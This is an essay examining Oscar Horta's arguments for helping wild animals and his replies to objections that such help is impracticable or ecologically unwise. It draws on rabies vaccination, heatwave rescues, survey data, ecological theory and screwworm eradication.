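# Oscar Horta's replies to the objections that helping wild animals is impossible or unwise

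## Horta's case for helping wild animals and the two objections to it

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live outside direct human control, from causes such as disease, hunger, weather, parasites and predation. Oscar Horta, a moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, argues that people should help these animals when they can do so without causing more harm to others. He co-founded Animal Ethics, a nonprofit that promotes research and education on the subject, and has defended this view in academic papers since at least 2010. His opponents raise two main objections. One is that such help cannot work. The other is that people should not attempt it, because it would be ecologically reckless, arrogant or disrespectful of nature or of the animals themselves.

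### The argument

Horta begins with sentience, the capacity to have good and bad experiences. A sentient animal can fare well or badly, so people can harm or benefit it. In *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, Horta (2015) argued that this is enough for its interests to count as much as similar human interests, mainly by rejecting other criteria. Some philosophers hold that only humans deserve full consideration, because only humans have certain intellectual abilities, bonds of solidarity, or power. But babies lack those abilities, and some people have neither power nor anyone who stands by them. Anyone who thinks these people deserve full consideration must therefore reject such criteria. Horta calls favouring humans anyway speciesism, which he defines as discrimination against those who do not belong to a certain species.

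Hunger hurts a deer just as much when a hard winter causes it as when a fence does. Horta therefore holds that harm of any origin gives people a pro tanto reason to help, which is a reason that other considerations can outweigh. A sympathetic reader may well resist this, since one can think cruelty to animals is wrong and still hold that people owe wild animals nothing beyond leaving them alone. Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, replied that a hands-off approach is unacceptable when the victims are human, and that only speciesism could make it acceptable for other animals. This reply works against anyone who believes in a duty to rescue strangers, but it has less force against someone who recognises only narrow rights against interference. Horta conceded in a 2020 interview with the Sentience Institute, a group that studies how moral concern expands, that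 such a theory might not require people to help.

Horta argues that people have a reason to help wild animals because these animals suffer greatly, but limits what that reason supports. *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics* (Horta 2018) sets a no-greater-harm condition, endorsing help "whenever that can be done without causing more harm to others". Horta had already written in 2015 that help must reduce total harm, so relieving some animals does not qualify if it sets off processes that make others suffer more elsewhere. For example, if rangers feed a starving herd through one winter, and the herd then grows and more animals starve the next winter, the feeding does not meet this condition. Providing food together with contraceptives, which Horta considered in 2013, might meet it.

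The condition leaves open how to measure "more harm". A utilitarian would add up the suffering and compare totals. Horta, who is not a utilitarian, told Q and Jojo (2025) in *【豆腐国际】Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)*, a Chinese podcast interview, that he is an egalitarian who wants as little suffering as possible but also wants to protect the worst-off. An act that spared thousands of animals mild discomfort but left a few in agony could satisfy the utilitarian reading and still seem wrong to him. In the 2020 interview, he treated weighing a majority against a minority as a separate problem and did not solve it. Both readings also require predicting how the help will affect other animals.

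### Why Horta thinks suffering prevails in nature

Many people assume that wild animals mostly live good lives with some hardship. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, called this the idyllic view and attributed it to people picturing animals such as tigers, whales and elephants, nearly always as adults. Most animals that come into existence are small, and most die before adulthood.

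If a population stays the same size, on average one offspring per parent survives to reproduce. So if a pair has 2,000 young over its lifetime, on average 1,998 of them die before reproducing. In general, if a pair has n young, the share that dies before reproducing is 1 − 2/n, which is half for a pair with four young and 99.9 per cent for a pair with 2,000. Large numbers of young are common. Horta cites averages of 6,000 to 20,000 eggs for the bullfrog, and some fish lay millions.

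In 2010 Horta expressed this with an equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the population size, r its rate of reproduction and K the largest population the environment can support. Biologists used to sort species into "r-selected" ones, with many young and little care, and "K-selected" ones, with few young and much care. Horta told the Sentience Institute that he now regrets using these terms, because the wider theory behind them made other predictions that turned out wrong. He had also treated K, which is a number of animals, as if it measured their odds of survival. His argument depends only on animals having many young and their populations staying roughly stable.

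The number of deaths does not measure suffering, so Horta needs two further premises. The first is that the usual causes of early death are painful, because young animals starve, freeze, dry out, are eaten by predators, or die from parasites that feed on them slowly. The second is that an animal that lives only a few hours or days has little chance to experience anything good. He infers that most such lives contain more suffering than enjoyment.

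Horta qualifies this claim in ways his critics sometimes overlook. Some eggs never hatch. Some young animals die before they become sentient or when they are barely sentient, and some die quickly. A juvenile fish may live for weeks or months and have good experiences. Horta accepted in 2015 that these facts reduce the total considerably, but he thought the numbers were too lopsided for them to reverse the balance.

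His worked example from 2010 lets us check that. He supposed that a million adult cod live in the Gulf of Maine and lay two million eggs each (males included, for simplicity). He gave each egg a one in ten chance of becoming a young fish, gave each young fish a one in ten chance of being sentient, and assumed it would suffer for only ten seconds. That gives 200 billion seconds of expected suffering, or about 6,338 years, each time the cod reproduce. This shows that the amount of suffering is enormous even on cautious assumptions, but not that suffering prevails over enjoyment. Together, the adults live a million years every year, and 200 billion seconds comes to about nine minutes a day for each adult. If the adults are sentient and enjoy themselves for longer than that, the total enjoyment lasts longer than the suffering. But if the young took an hour to die instead of ten seconds, their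 suffering would exceed two million years, more than twice the time the adults live in a year. The balance therefore depends on how long and how intensely very young animals suffer, and Horta says that no ready measure of this exists.

Other writers dispute the prevalence claim for related reasons. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had published the argument from numbers of offspring in 1995, in the paper that proposed welfare biology, the study of how well or badly animals fare in their environments. In a 2019 paper, he and Zach Groff took the weaker position that nobody knows whether suffering or enjoyment dominates. Horta reads them as assuming that evolution can produce pleasure as easily as pain. He thinks pain comes more easily, and he points to human life, where causing suffering takes little effort and causing pleasure takes a lot. The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak support for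 a claim about fish and insects. In the same Sentience Institute interview, he separated two claims that readers often confuse: that most wild animals have lives with more bad than good in them, and that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment. He believes both but is less sure of the second, because the animals with good lives tend to be the ones that live long.

The duty to help does not depend on either proposition. Most people think that human life is good on the whole, and they still try to reduce disease and hunger. Horta made this point in 2010, and for an egalitarian the duty holds as long as some animals have very bad lives. The prevalence claim does affect decisions about how many animals there should be. Horta opposed the greening of natural deserts in 2018 because more plant growth could bring more animals into existence to suffer and die young. Someone who thinks that wild lives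 are mostly good would see that differently, but could still agree with him about treating sick wild animals.

### Two objections that need different answers

The impracticability objection is the empirical claim that nothing people can do would effectively reduce wild animal suffering. As stated, it is refuted by a single success, such as a vaccination campaign that spares wild animals a painful disease. An objector can then reply that people can help thousands of animals but never the vast numbers that die young. Refuting that version would require evidence that people can help on a far larger scale, and rescuing a single deer provides very little.

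The inadvisability objection is that people should not try to help wild animals. Horta and Teran (2023), in *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively*, call the moral versions of it "normative objections", but people who raise it may have different worries. Someone who fears ecological damage may share all of Horta's values. His own condition already rules out help that backfires, so he and this person disagree about what the effects of helping would be. Delon and Purves (2018), for example, grant in *Wild animal suffering is intractable* that suffering gives a reason to prevent it, but doubt that anyone can foresee whether intervening in ecosystems would reduce it.

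A person who values ecosystems or wild processes for their own sake could think even a perfectly safe and effective programme wrong, because it would replace something valuable. Better predictions would not answer this objection, so Horta has to argue about what has value and how much. The charge of arrogance is about the people who step in and what entitles them to manage other creatures' lives, so proof that they would succeed does not answer it either.

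In 2010, Horta did not separate the objection that intervention is too dangerous from the objection that people have no right to intervene. He answered both by accusing critics of inconsistency. People constantly reshape nature for farming, mining and building, and conservationists do it to restore landscapes, yet few people object unless the purpose is to benefit animals. This is a fair criticism of anyone who objects only to helping animals. It does not answer a critic who also opposes the other interventions, such as mining, and it cannot show that a particular measure is safe.

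### How the replies developed

That first paper was mostly about the prevalence of suffering. Horta mentioned feeding animals in severe winters and curing their diseases, but he thought such help would reach only a small number and leave the main problem untouched. He wanted advocates to give public debate, research and the case against speciesism priority over particular interventions. In another 2010 paper, *The ethics of the ecology of fear against the nonspeciesist paradigm*, he argued that people already intervene in nature for human or environmental ends, and that they should do it to reduce harm to animals.

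Horta answered the practicability objection more fully in 2013, in response to *Zoopolis*, a book in which the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as sovereign communities that outsiders may assist only within limits. They doubted that extensive intervention could succeed. Horta replied by citing their own remark that if fallibility were the only objection, people could begin with small pilot projects and learn from them. He concluded that aid such as vaccination, rescue and food in times of starvation can go ahead now, while deliberate large-scale change to whole populations or ecosystems should wait for research. This distinction runs through his later work. Donaldson and Kymlicka's reply in the same journal, *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), defended the moral importance of boundaries between communities. In 2015 Horta argued explicitly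 that if help might backfire for lack of knowledge, that is a reason to acquire the knowledge.

Horta published *Animal Suffering in Nature* (2017), subtitled "The Case for Intervention", in *Environmental Ethics*, a journal where several of the environmental philosophers he criticises had also published. In the 2018 paper, he examined their theories in turn and proposed that people start in places that humans have already transformed. On the two objections, he wrote there that the major obstacle is moral and not technical, because people may not accept that animals in nature should receive help. If he is right, showing that aid works will not be enough to persuade them. But his judgement fits present aid much better than the redesign of ecosystems, where ignorance is plainly an obstacle too.

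Horta's *Making a Stand for Animals* (2022) brought his general case for animals to a wider public. According to a University of Copenhagen review of the same title (2023), he translated the book himself from a 2017 Spanish work, and in it he calls himself "an animal activist and moral philosopher".

Horta's paper with Teran reverses the emphasis of his 2010 work by putting particular interventions first, and it names the two objections separately. Its conclusion is more limited than a general defence of intervention. Horta and Teran claim that the objections fail against "the most promising ways of helping wild animals", most of them already in use or easy to introduce. In *Animals and Longtermism*, a paper on the long-term future of animals, Horta and Rozas (2024) write that such initiatives could do more good in future as people learn how to help and how to avoid unintended harm to other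 animals, but that wild animal suffering could also increase substantially.

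## Rescues, vaccination and help in cities as a reply to "it cannot be done"

Horta and Teran answer the impracticability objection mainly by pointing to help that wild animals already get. According to the summary in Animal Ethics' *A new academic paper responds to objections against helping wild animals* (2023), they begin with rescue from harmful weather, vaccination, and projects for synanthropic animals, the undomesticated animals that live in or near human settlements. They then discuss measures that they consider noncontroversial and that may reduce suffering across a whole ecosystem, followed by research that would explain what harms wild animals and how to prevent it. After this, they reply briefly to the objection itself. People already help some wild animals and could easily help more, so the claim that people can do nothing "does not present a serious challenge".

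The logic of this reply is hard to fault, so its strength depends on how good the examples are. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

### Rescue from heat and cold

*Investigating the welfare of wild animals in urban environments* (Ross 2021), a report published by Animal Ethics, describes how people in Australia help flying foxes, large fruit bats, through heatwaves. On one day in January 2014, heat killed more than 45,500 of them in southeast Queensland. Carers spray overheated bats with hoses or hand-held sprayers, and the bats often become more alert, lick the water and climb higher into the trees. Sprinklers can cool a whole camp at once, but their noise and motion may disturb the bats, and under some conditions the extra humidity may make heat stress worse. Ross wants more trials to find out which method works best.

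Cold endangers reptiles because they depend on their surroundings for warmth. Rescue centres take in turtles that the cold has immobilised, warm them slowly and check them for injuries. Ross suggests similar centres for Florida's green iguanas, which stiffen and fall out of trees when the temperature drops below about 10 °C, but this is still only a proposal.

These rescues help the animals they reach. The evidence for spraying is mostly the bats' immediate response, which is weaker than a comparison of survival in sprayed and unsprayed camps would be. The rescues also depend on finding animals when they need help, and few wild animals are as easy to find as these. Flying foxes roost together in large numbers, often in cities, and stunned iguanas lie still on people's lawns.

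### How vaccination clears rabies from a region

Vaccination can reach animals that nobody ever sees, and rabies is the best-documented case. The virus inflames the brain and can cause fever, confusion and paralysis. Once symptoms appear, the animal almost always dies. For much of the twentieth century, authorities tried to control rabies in wildlife by killing animals with traps, strychnine baits and gas in dens. *A Global Perspective on Oral Vaccination of Wildlife against Rabies* (Rupprecht, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the method that largely replaced the killing, in which animals swallow a vaccine hidden in bait.

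The vaccine is a weakened rabies virus, or a different virus that carries a rabies gene. It has to reach tissue in the mouth, because a carnivore's stomach destroys it. In an early experiment, researchers put vaccine straight into the stomachs of eleven foxes and later gave them a lethal dose of rabies. Ten of them died, as did all six unvaccinated foxes. Manufacturers now seal the liquid in a plastic packet and surround it with something like fishmeal. Discover's *Deadly Animal Diseases Can Jump to Humans. Is Vaccinating Wildlife the Answer?* describes how the vaccine squirts into a coyote's mouth when the animal's teeth pierce the plastic. The bait works only if the animal chews it. When researchers in Israel fed baits to packs of guard dogs, the dogs competed for them and swallowed them without chewing, and at most 28 per cent showed an immune response.

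Aircraft drop most of the baits, and workers place others by hand or at bait stations in built-up areas. European programmes have typically used 20 to 25 baits per square kilometre each spring and autumn, according to *Rabies Reemergence, Central Europe, 2022–2024*. To check whether the right animals eat the baits, many programmes have added tetracycline, an antibiotic that leaves a lasting mark in teeth and bones. A marked tooth shows that an animal ate bait, but the animal may have left the vaccine packet untouched, so biologists also test blood for antibodies.

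A rabid fox spreads the virus by biting. Suppose it would infect R other foxes if none were immune. If a share p of the foxes is immune, it infects about R(1 − p) others, and the outbreak dies out once that number stays below one. With R = 2, immunity in just over half the foxes is enough, so the vaccine also protects foxes that never found a bait.

The American results roughly fit this. In Texas, an average of 56 per cent of coyotes and 62 per cent of grey foxes had antibodies after baiting. The coyote strain of rabies has not appeared there since 2005, and the grey fox strain has not appeared since 2013. Among raccoons in the eastern United States, an average of about 33 per cent had antibodies between 1997 and 2007, and vaccination has contained the raccoon strain without eliminating it. Antibodies are an imperfect guide to protection, though. In one laboratory study of wild-caught raccoons,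 24 per cent of those without antibodies survived a dose of rabies, while 17 per cent of those with antibodies died.

Europe has the longest record, starting with the first field trial in Switzerland in 1978. By 2022, thirty European countries had distributed roughly 900 million baits. Reported rabies cases peaked at about 24,300 in 1984. In the European Union they fell from more than 1,500 in 2010 to eight in 2018, according to *The Challenge of Lyssavirus Infections in Domestic and Other Animals*. Changes in testing and reporting may account for part of such declines, according to *Epidemiological Analysis of Rabies Outbreaks in the European Union and Türkiye (2013–2023)*. But those changes do not easily explain why particular strains vanish after baiting starts. In Israel, the strains that had circulated among wild animals before baiting were gone within five years.

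Animal Ethics' *Vaccinating and healing sick animals* goes further and says vaccination "successfully eradicated the disease in most of Europe by 2010". This is too strong, because nine EU countries still had rabies that year. The virus has since returned to central Europe from the east. *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* lists 89 cases for 2024 from routine testing of suspect animals, 43 of them in Poland, which had seven the year before. *Rage*, by the French health and safety agency ANSES, says fox vaccination appears to have brought the spread under control in Poland, Hungary and Slovakia, but that Romania has suspended its programme. Interruptions quickly reduce coverage and help the virus spread, according to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2026).

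Vaccination can clear rabies from a region, but somebody has to keep paying for it wherever infected animals can cross the border. That makes the help expensive but not impossible, and childhood vaccination has the same drawback. The risk from the vaccine is tiny. *Human safety of SPBN GASGAS for oral rabies vaccination of dogs* gives about two dozen known cases of rabies that early vaccines caused in animals, or one per 48 million doses.

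### Does it matter that people did this for themselves?

Governments ran nearly all of these programmes to protect people, pets and livestock. Ontario began vaccinating foxes after human deaths, livestock losses and rising medical costs. The Texas programme cost about $26 million between 1995 and 2006 and had estimated economic benefits of $89 million to $346 million.

Horta still thinks such programmes are good evidence that wild animals can be helped. In *Scientists’ attitudes toward improving the welfare of animals in the wild*, Horta (2019) pointed out that people rescue, feed, vaccinate and treat wild animals for many purposes, and argued that this gives a firm foundation for research into doing so for the animals' sake. He is surely right about the technique, since a vaccine protects a fox in the same way regardless of who pays for it or why.

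Vaccination may be harder to fund when a disease harms only wild animals, because preventing it saves nothing on medical bills. Canada's experience with rabies gives some idea of what happens without such savings. Its provinces have vaccinated wild animals where the savings seemed to justify the expense, but not against skunk rabies on the western prairies or fox rabies in the Arctic, where the areas are vast and the economic gain is small. Horta can say that this reflects how little people care about the animals, which would fit his view that the main obstacle is moral. I think this is only part of the explanation, because even someone who cares a great deal has to consider that money spent on vaccine baits in the Arctic could help other animals instead.

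The motive also affects what happens to the animals. During an outbreak among jackals in 2017 and 2018, Israeli authorities dropped up to 150 baits per square kilometre and also shot more than 6,000 jackals. The outbreak ended, so the campaign succeeded by the authorities' standards, but it probably would not meet Horta's no-greater-harm condition. In Europe, by contrast, vaccination replaced poisoning foxes and gassing their dens, so it spared foxes these methods as well as rabies.

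A few efforts do seem to be for the animals themselves. Volunteers in Tasmania treat wombats for mange, a painful skin disease caused by burrowing mites. The medicine comes from a flap they fix above the burrow entrance. Animal Ethics notes that mange is unlikely to wipe out wombats and that there are no reports of wombats passing it to domesticated animals, so neither conservation nor farming explains the work. This answers the worry about motive, but the effort is far smaller than rabies vaccination, and the treatment takes several weeks.

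### Animals in cities

For wild animals that live alongside people, Ross recommends wildlife passages across roads, nest boxes, extra water in hot weather and regular disinfection of bird feeders, which can spread salmonella. Cleaner streets might reduce "stringfoot", an injury that pigeons get when thread or hair tightens around their toes. Researchers found more foot mutilations in areas with more people, which suggests that human litter causes them, but they did not test whether cleaning prevents the injuries. Ross also warns that artificial shelters can do harm and need monitoring.

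The city examples are weaker evidence than rabies vaccination that helping wild animals works, but they have other advantages. Animals are easier to study in cities, and people who dislike interference in wild nature have less reason to object there. Scientists told Horta's team in interviews that cities make study easier, and those interviews led to the survey on which he and Teran rely.

### What the scientists were asked

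For the 2019 study, Horta and colleagues invited 386 scientists and interviewed 15. Most supported most kinds of help, but only under certain conditions, such as when humans had caused the harm or sound research had ruled out side effects worse than the problem. The team judged three kinds of help promising and surveyed a larger group about them in Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020).

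They sent 3,905 emails to scholars in biology, ecology, veterinary science and related fields, and 111 replied, or 2.8 per cent. Volunteers also recruited 226 students. Each respondent read about three imaginary research projects: a vaccine against a painful illness in a species that was not threatened, ways to reduce harm to animals in cities, and ways to help animals survive extreme weather. These are the shares of scholars who agreed with each statement:

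| Research project | It would produce useful knowledge | Fellow scholars would support it | University departments would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in cities | 92% | 85% | 62% |
| Vaccination | 89% | 80% | 56% |
| Extreme weather | 85% | 74% | 73% |

Students, like the scholars, named funding as an obstacle more often than anything else. Only a minority of the obstacles the two groups named concerned interfering in nature.

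The response rate was low, so 92 per cent of the 111 respondents is about 102 people, only 2.6 per cent of the scholars who received an email. Animal Ethics acknowledges that sympathetic scholars were probably more likely to reply, and that the low rate may mean most scholars find the topic uninteresting. It tried to compensate by asking what colleagues and departments would support, but those answers come from the same self-selected people, who may misjudge their colleagues. Even so, respondents were much less hopeful about support from departments than about the value of the research, most of all for vaccination.

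Even a representative sample would not have shown that the help works, because the respondents rated research, and someone can think a study worthwhile precisely because they doubt the method. The vaccination scenario also described a vaccine "that would stop the spread of the disease", so it assumed success. Some respondents may have supported the projects for reasons other than the animals' welfare. One scholar wrote that the weather project would win strong support if it were presented as ecology and evolution. Animal Ethics nevertheless concluded that experts regard helping wild animals as tractable, and claimed in its announcement of the 2023 paper that the survey shows scepticism to be misguided.

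Horta was on the survey team and co-founded the organisation that published the survey, so it is not independent support for his position. His involvement is no reason to distrust the figures, especially as the report openly states its weaknesses. The survey is most useful for choosing which research to propose first, and the case that help can work has to rest on the field results.

### Less disease and less suffering

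Those results refute the claim that people can do nothing, but not the objection that they can never help the vast numbers of animals that die young. Europe's worst year for rabies had about 24,300 reported cases. On Horta's figures, two bullfrogs can produce about that many young. Many rabid foxes go unreported, and a fox is more clearly sentient than a tadpole, but there are a great many bullfrogs. Horta and Teran propose ecosystem-level measures for problems of this size, but claim only that these measures "may reduce aggregate suffering".

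Reducing a disease also does not necessarily reduce suffering. A fox that escapes rabies dies later of something else. The fox probably still gains, because rabies is such a bad death, but other animals may lose. In South Dakota, people vaccinated prairie dogs (burrowing rodents) against plague, mainly to protect the black-footed ferrets that eat them. More than 95 per cent of vaccinated prairie dogs survive infection, but Animal Ethics concedes that they benefit only until healthy ferrets catch them.

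Horta's no-greater-harm condition requires him to count such effects, but rabies programmes track baits, antibodies and rabid animals, not these effects. In *Improving wild animal welfare reliably*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that eliminating an unusually severe disease would probably do good overall, even if the population then grew until something else limited it. Another thought this possible but wanted to see population models for each case.

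## Ecological risk and the case for large-scale action later

Delon and Purves argue that nobody can justify large-scale action at present, even if rescues work. Asked whether people could at least try small measures, they answer "Yes, we could!" Freeing a deer from a fence will not upset an ecosystem. But it prevents only a tiny fraction of the suffering in the wild, and once people scale a measure up far enough to matter, they can no longer foresee its effects. Horta therefore cannot refute their argument by pointing to carers who have cooled flying foxes or volunteers who have treated wombats.

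Like Horta, they hold that people may intervene only if sufficiently confident that doing so will not make matters worse. They doubt that anyone could be that confident about a measure large enough to matter.

### Why ecosystems are hard to predict

Delon and Purves rely on a newer approach in ecology, in which an ecosystem can settle into any of several regimes rather than returning to a single balance after a disturbance, as ecologists used to think. A regime is a range of conditions in which the ecosystem tends to stay. For example, a clear, shallow lake full of water plants can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then suddenly turn murky with algae. Cutting the fertiliser back to its old level may not restore the plants, because too little light now reaches the bottom.

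Resilience is how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb while staying in its regime and how quickly it recovers. It depends partly on functional redundancy, which means that several species play the same role, so others can compensate if one declines. Ecosystems are also path dependent, meaning that the odds of each possible outcome depend on how the system started and what has happened to it since. Two lakes that look alike may therefore respond differently to the same treatment, so testing a measure in one may not show how it would work in the other.

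Delon and Purves apply these ideas to two proposals. One, from the philosopher Kyle Johannsen, is to use a gene drive to lower the fertility of animals that have many young. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so most offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a population even if it reduces the number of young. The other proposal, which Jeff McMahan suggested and David Pearce developed, is to genetically modify predators so that they stop hunting and live on plants or cultured meat.

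Lower fertility could harm the species it is meant to help. Animals that breed fast can recover from an epidemic or habitat loss, and they may die out if they lose that ability. Their predators may then starve. Johannsen foresaw both dangers and suggested engineering plants that carnivores could eat. Delon and Purves reply that well-fed cats still hunt, that the new plants might become invasive, and that plant-eating predators could compete with their former prey for food. Geneticists could release a second gene drive to overwrite the first, but this might not undo the ecological damage. In long-lived species a drive could take decades or centuries to spread, and by then climate change may have altered the ecosystem it was designed for.

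This is a strong case against both proposals, but it is less clear that it applies to every large-scale intervention. Delon and Purves chose the two proposals as representative of any large-scale attempt, but vaccinating foxes across much of Europe was also large-scale, and it did not change any species' genome or diet.

Delon and Purves's ecological claims also do not by themselves support their conclusion about suffering. An ecosystem that loses resilience becomes harder to predict, but that does not make it worse for the animals in it. If Horta is right that most small animals have bad lives, a collapse that left fewer of them might even reduce suffering. Delon and Purves acknowledge this, but answer that nobody can rely on ecological damage having only that effect. They conclude that large-scale interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it. Even odds alone give no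 reason either to intervene or to leave nature as it is. Delon and Purves therefore need further reasons against intervening, and they offer some, including the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

### Starting small and learning

Horta argues that people should respond to ecological ignorance in stages, by giving the aid they can now, studying its effects, building up welfare biology, and attempting more as they learn. In a conference talk, *Promoting welfare biology*, Horta (2018) described creating this field as a current aim. According to Animal Ethics, he and Teran consider weather rescues, vaccination and help in cities "especially promising at this point" because they could lead to further work.

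Helping animals now could speed up research. A vaccination programme gives biologists treated animals to follow and untreated ones to compare them with. It also creates jobs and budgets for people who might not otherwise study the subject, and it gets the public used to the idea of helping. There is a precedent in farming, where animal welfare science grew in the twentieth century largely because the public wanted better treatment for animals and governments needed evidence to act on. Animal Ethics' *Wild animal suffering caused by fires and ways to prevent it* applies this reasoning when it recommends measures that are noncontroversial, make a difference soon and can encourage further research, such as protocols for helping animals during and after fires.

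Welfare biologists could build on the work of ecologists, who already record at what ages animals die and what kills them but rarely ask how long a death took or how much it hurt. Without such information, people cannot judge an intervention even after it is over. Delon and Purves note that nobody knows whether eliminating the European wolf raised or lowered total suffering. The field therefore needs ways to measure welfare as well as better forecasts. Animal Ethics' *Strategic considerations for effective wild animal suffering work* advises researchers to concentrate for now on high-priority questions rather than foundational ones.

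Horta's plan is weakest at the step from giving aid to learning from it. People have vaccinated foxes against rabies for more than four decades but have learned very little about whether this reduces the suffering of foxes or the animals they eat. Present aid will speed up welfare biology only if someone also funds research on what happens to the animals afterwards, including untreated animals.

The ecosystem-level measures that Horta and Teran call noncontroversial are more ambitious than rescue. Fertility control fits this description. *The ethical implications of wild animal suffering for conservation and wildlife management* (Katz, 2025) cites their paper for one form of it, immunocontraception, which uses a vaccine to make an animal's immune system attack something the animal needs to reproduce, such as a hormone or the coating of its eggs. People can inject the vaccine, fire it from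 a dart gun or put it in food.

When animals have fewer young, each animal faces less competition for food. Animal Ethics' *Contraception in Wild Animals* reports that animals are usually larger, heavier and healthier when their population is below the number their environment can support. But Wild Animal Initiative's *New paper*, an interview, reports that researchers have barely studied contraception as a way to improve the welfare of whole populations, and calls for thorough research before anyone uses it for this purpose in the wild. The method may be "noncontroversial", but its effects on an ecosystem remain uncertain.

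### When fewer die of disease and more starve

A hypothetical population can illustrate why fertility matters so much. Of 1,000 young animals, 400 die of a disease, 500 starve and 100 survive. If vaccination then ends the disease but the food still supports only 100 animals, 900 starve, and the total number of deaths is unchanged.

Let d stand for how bad a death from the disease is, and s for how bad a death from starvation is. The deaths involve 400d + 500s of suffering before vaccination and 900s after it, so vaccination reduces suffering by 400(d − s) if the disease is the worse death, but increases suffering if starvation is worse.

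Now suppose that fertility control cuts births to 600 and vaccination also ends the disease. Then 500 starve and 100 survive, so the total is 500s, which is lower than the original total no matter which death is worse.

Most of the benefit of combining fertility control with vaccination comes from fertility control, so we cannot conclude that fertility control makes vaccination safe. If people use fertility control alone, the disease still kills 40 per cent of the young. Of the 600 born, 240 die of disease and 260 starve. In the table, each death from starvation is one unit of suffering, and each death from disease is either two units or half a unit.

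| Measure | Deaths from disease | Deaths from starvation | Suffering if disease is twice as bad | Suffering if disease is half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 | 1,300 | 700 |
| Vaccination | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Fertility control | 240 | 260 | 740 | 380 |
| Both | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

If the disease causes the milder death, adding vaccination to fertility control raises the total from 380 to 500. People still have to know which death is worse before they vaccinate.

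The illustration leaves out the possibility that vaccinated young live longer before they starve and enjoy some of that time. The 400 animals that are never born count as a gain only if their lives would have been bad. The illustration also leaves out predators, which might go hungry or might eat some of the animals that would otherwise starve.

Starting with the worst diseases could improve the odds. Katz suggests chronic wasting disease, which makes deer decline over 15 to 34 months, and myxomatosis, which gives rabbits severe skin tumours and lasts between a week and a month. A participant in *Improving wild animal welfare reliably* proposed addressing the causes of suffering in order of severity, but added that the worst might be too rare to justify the cost.

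Contraceptive darts and treated food may be suitable for deer, but it is hard to see how anyone could use them on cod or bullfrogs, which have far more young. A gene drive may be the only realistic way to control those animals' fertility, in which case Delon and Purves's objection applies in full.

### Screwworm eradication

The campaign against the New World screwworm shows that people can act on a very large scale without a gene drive. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, and hundreds of larvae hatch and eat the flesh. Between 20 and 80 per cent of infested animals die, and people who have had screwworms describe the pain as excruciating. Governments eradicated the fly from North America as far south as the Darién jungle, where Panama meets Colombia, to protect livestock, and wild animals benefited too.

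The method is to breed huge numbers of the flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them. A female normally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch. The method becomes more effective as the flies become rarer. Suppose an area has a million wild males and workers release nine million sterile ones. Only one wild female in ten then finds a fertile mate. Even if the population would otherwise grow fivefold in each generation, it falls by half. If workers release another nine million, only one female in 19 finds a fertile mate, and the number of wild males falls to about 132,000. After two more rounds, about 50 wild males are left.

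Sterile flies also leave no descendants, so people can end the intervention by stopping the releases. That makes it much easier to control than a gene drive, even though it covers a continent.

The eradication of screwworms doesn't fit a simple choice between tiny rescues and unpredictable transformations. People predicted that the flies would disappear from a vast area, and they did. It is harder to say whether total suffering fell, since a fawn that escapes screwworms may starve the following winter. But being eaten alive by larvae is so bad that it may well be worse than the death that replaces it.

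Screwworms have since returned to Mesoamerica, the region from southern Mexico through Central America. *Screwworm reemergence, illegal cattle movements, and emerging risks to wildlife* (Keatts, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) discusses the role of cattle smuggling in their return. In north-western Costa Rica, researchers confirmed infestations in four Baird's tapirs between August 2024 and April 2025, the first in five years of monitoring. WCS's *Screwworm Fight Must Include Wildlife Surveillance* warns that infestations in remote places may go unnoticed because inspectors do not routinely check wild animals as they do livestock.

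A campaign called Screwworm Free Future wants to extend eradication to South America. The economic case is good, because the fly causes heavy livestock losses there and clearing the continent would remove the main source of new invasions. But the species is native only to the Americas, so eradicating it throughout them would make it extinct in the wild. Stopping the releases would then no longer be enough to reverse the policy, because restoring the fly would require a captive breeding colony.

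### Acting before the research is finished

Irreversible changes of this kind are central to Katz's reply to Delon and Purves. He drafted the argument in his thesis and published it as *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026). He holds that research for the distant future is not enough, because vast numbers of wild animals are suffering now. But he also thinks people should give extra weight to changes they cannot undo.

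Katz is more critical of rescues than Delon and Purves are. A rescued animal will compete with others for food, so another animal may die as a result. He compares this with feral cats. If people only feed them, the colony grows until food is short again, whereas neutering leaves fewer cats competing. This challenges the first stage of Horta's plan, because his no-greater-harm condition applies to rescues as well as to gene drives. Katz shows that rescue is an unreliable way to reduce suffering overall, but he does not show that a typical rescue does more harm than good.

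For larger measures, Katz proposes subtracting an "irreversibility premium" from the expected benefit. If W is the expected gain in welfare, λ the risk of an irreversible change and C the value of the future opportunities that would be lost, the measure is worth W − λC. If the gain were 50 and the possible loss 1,000, the measure would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 5 per cent. Katz cares about losing species because people may later want them as components of ecosystems where animals fare better. Beavers, which shape whole habitats and do little direct harm to other animals, would carry a high premium. The premium for the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* would be lower because other species could probably take over its ecological role. Nobody can yet put a number on C, and Katz accepts that decisions in the near future will rest on best guesses.

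Besides the worst diseases, Horta would target parasites with small ecological roles, such as the warble fly, whose larvae burrow through the flesh of deer and cattle. He also favours intervening in cities, where the species are mostly adaptable and common elsewhere, and on "ecological islands", real islands or fenced reserves where people could test riskier measures. He rules out eradicating most predators in the foreseeable future.

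According to Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, the published version also contains a discount for disturbance. Major disturbances tend to favour animals that breed fast and die young, so they may increase suffering. This gives Delon and Purves some support, because it suggests that the unforeseen effects of a large disturbance are more likely to be bad than good.

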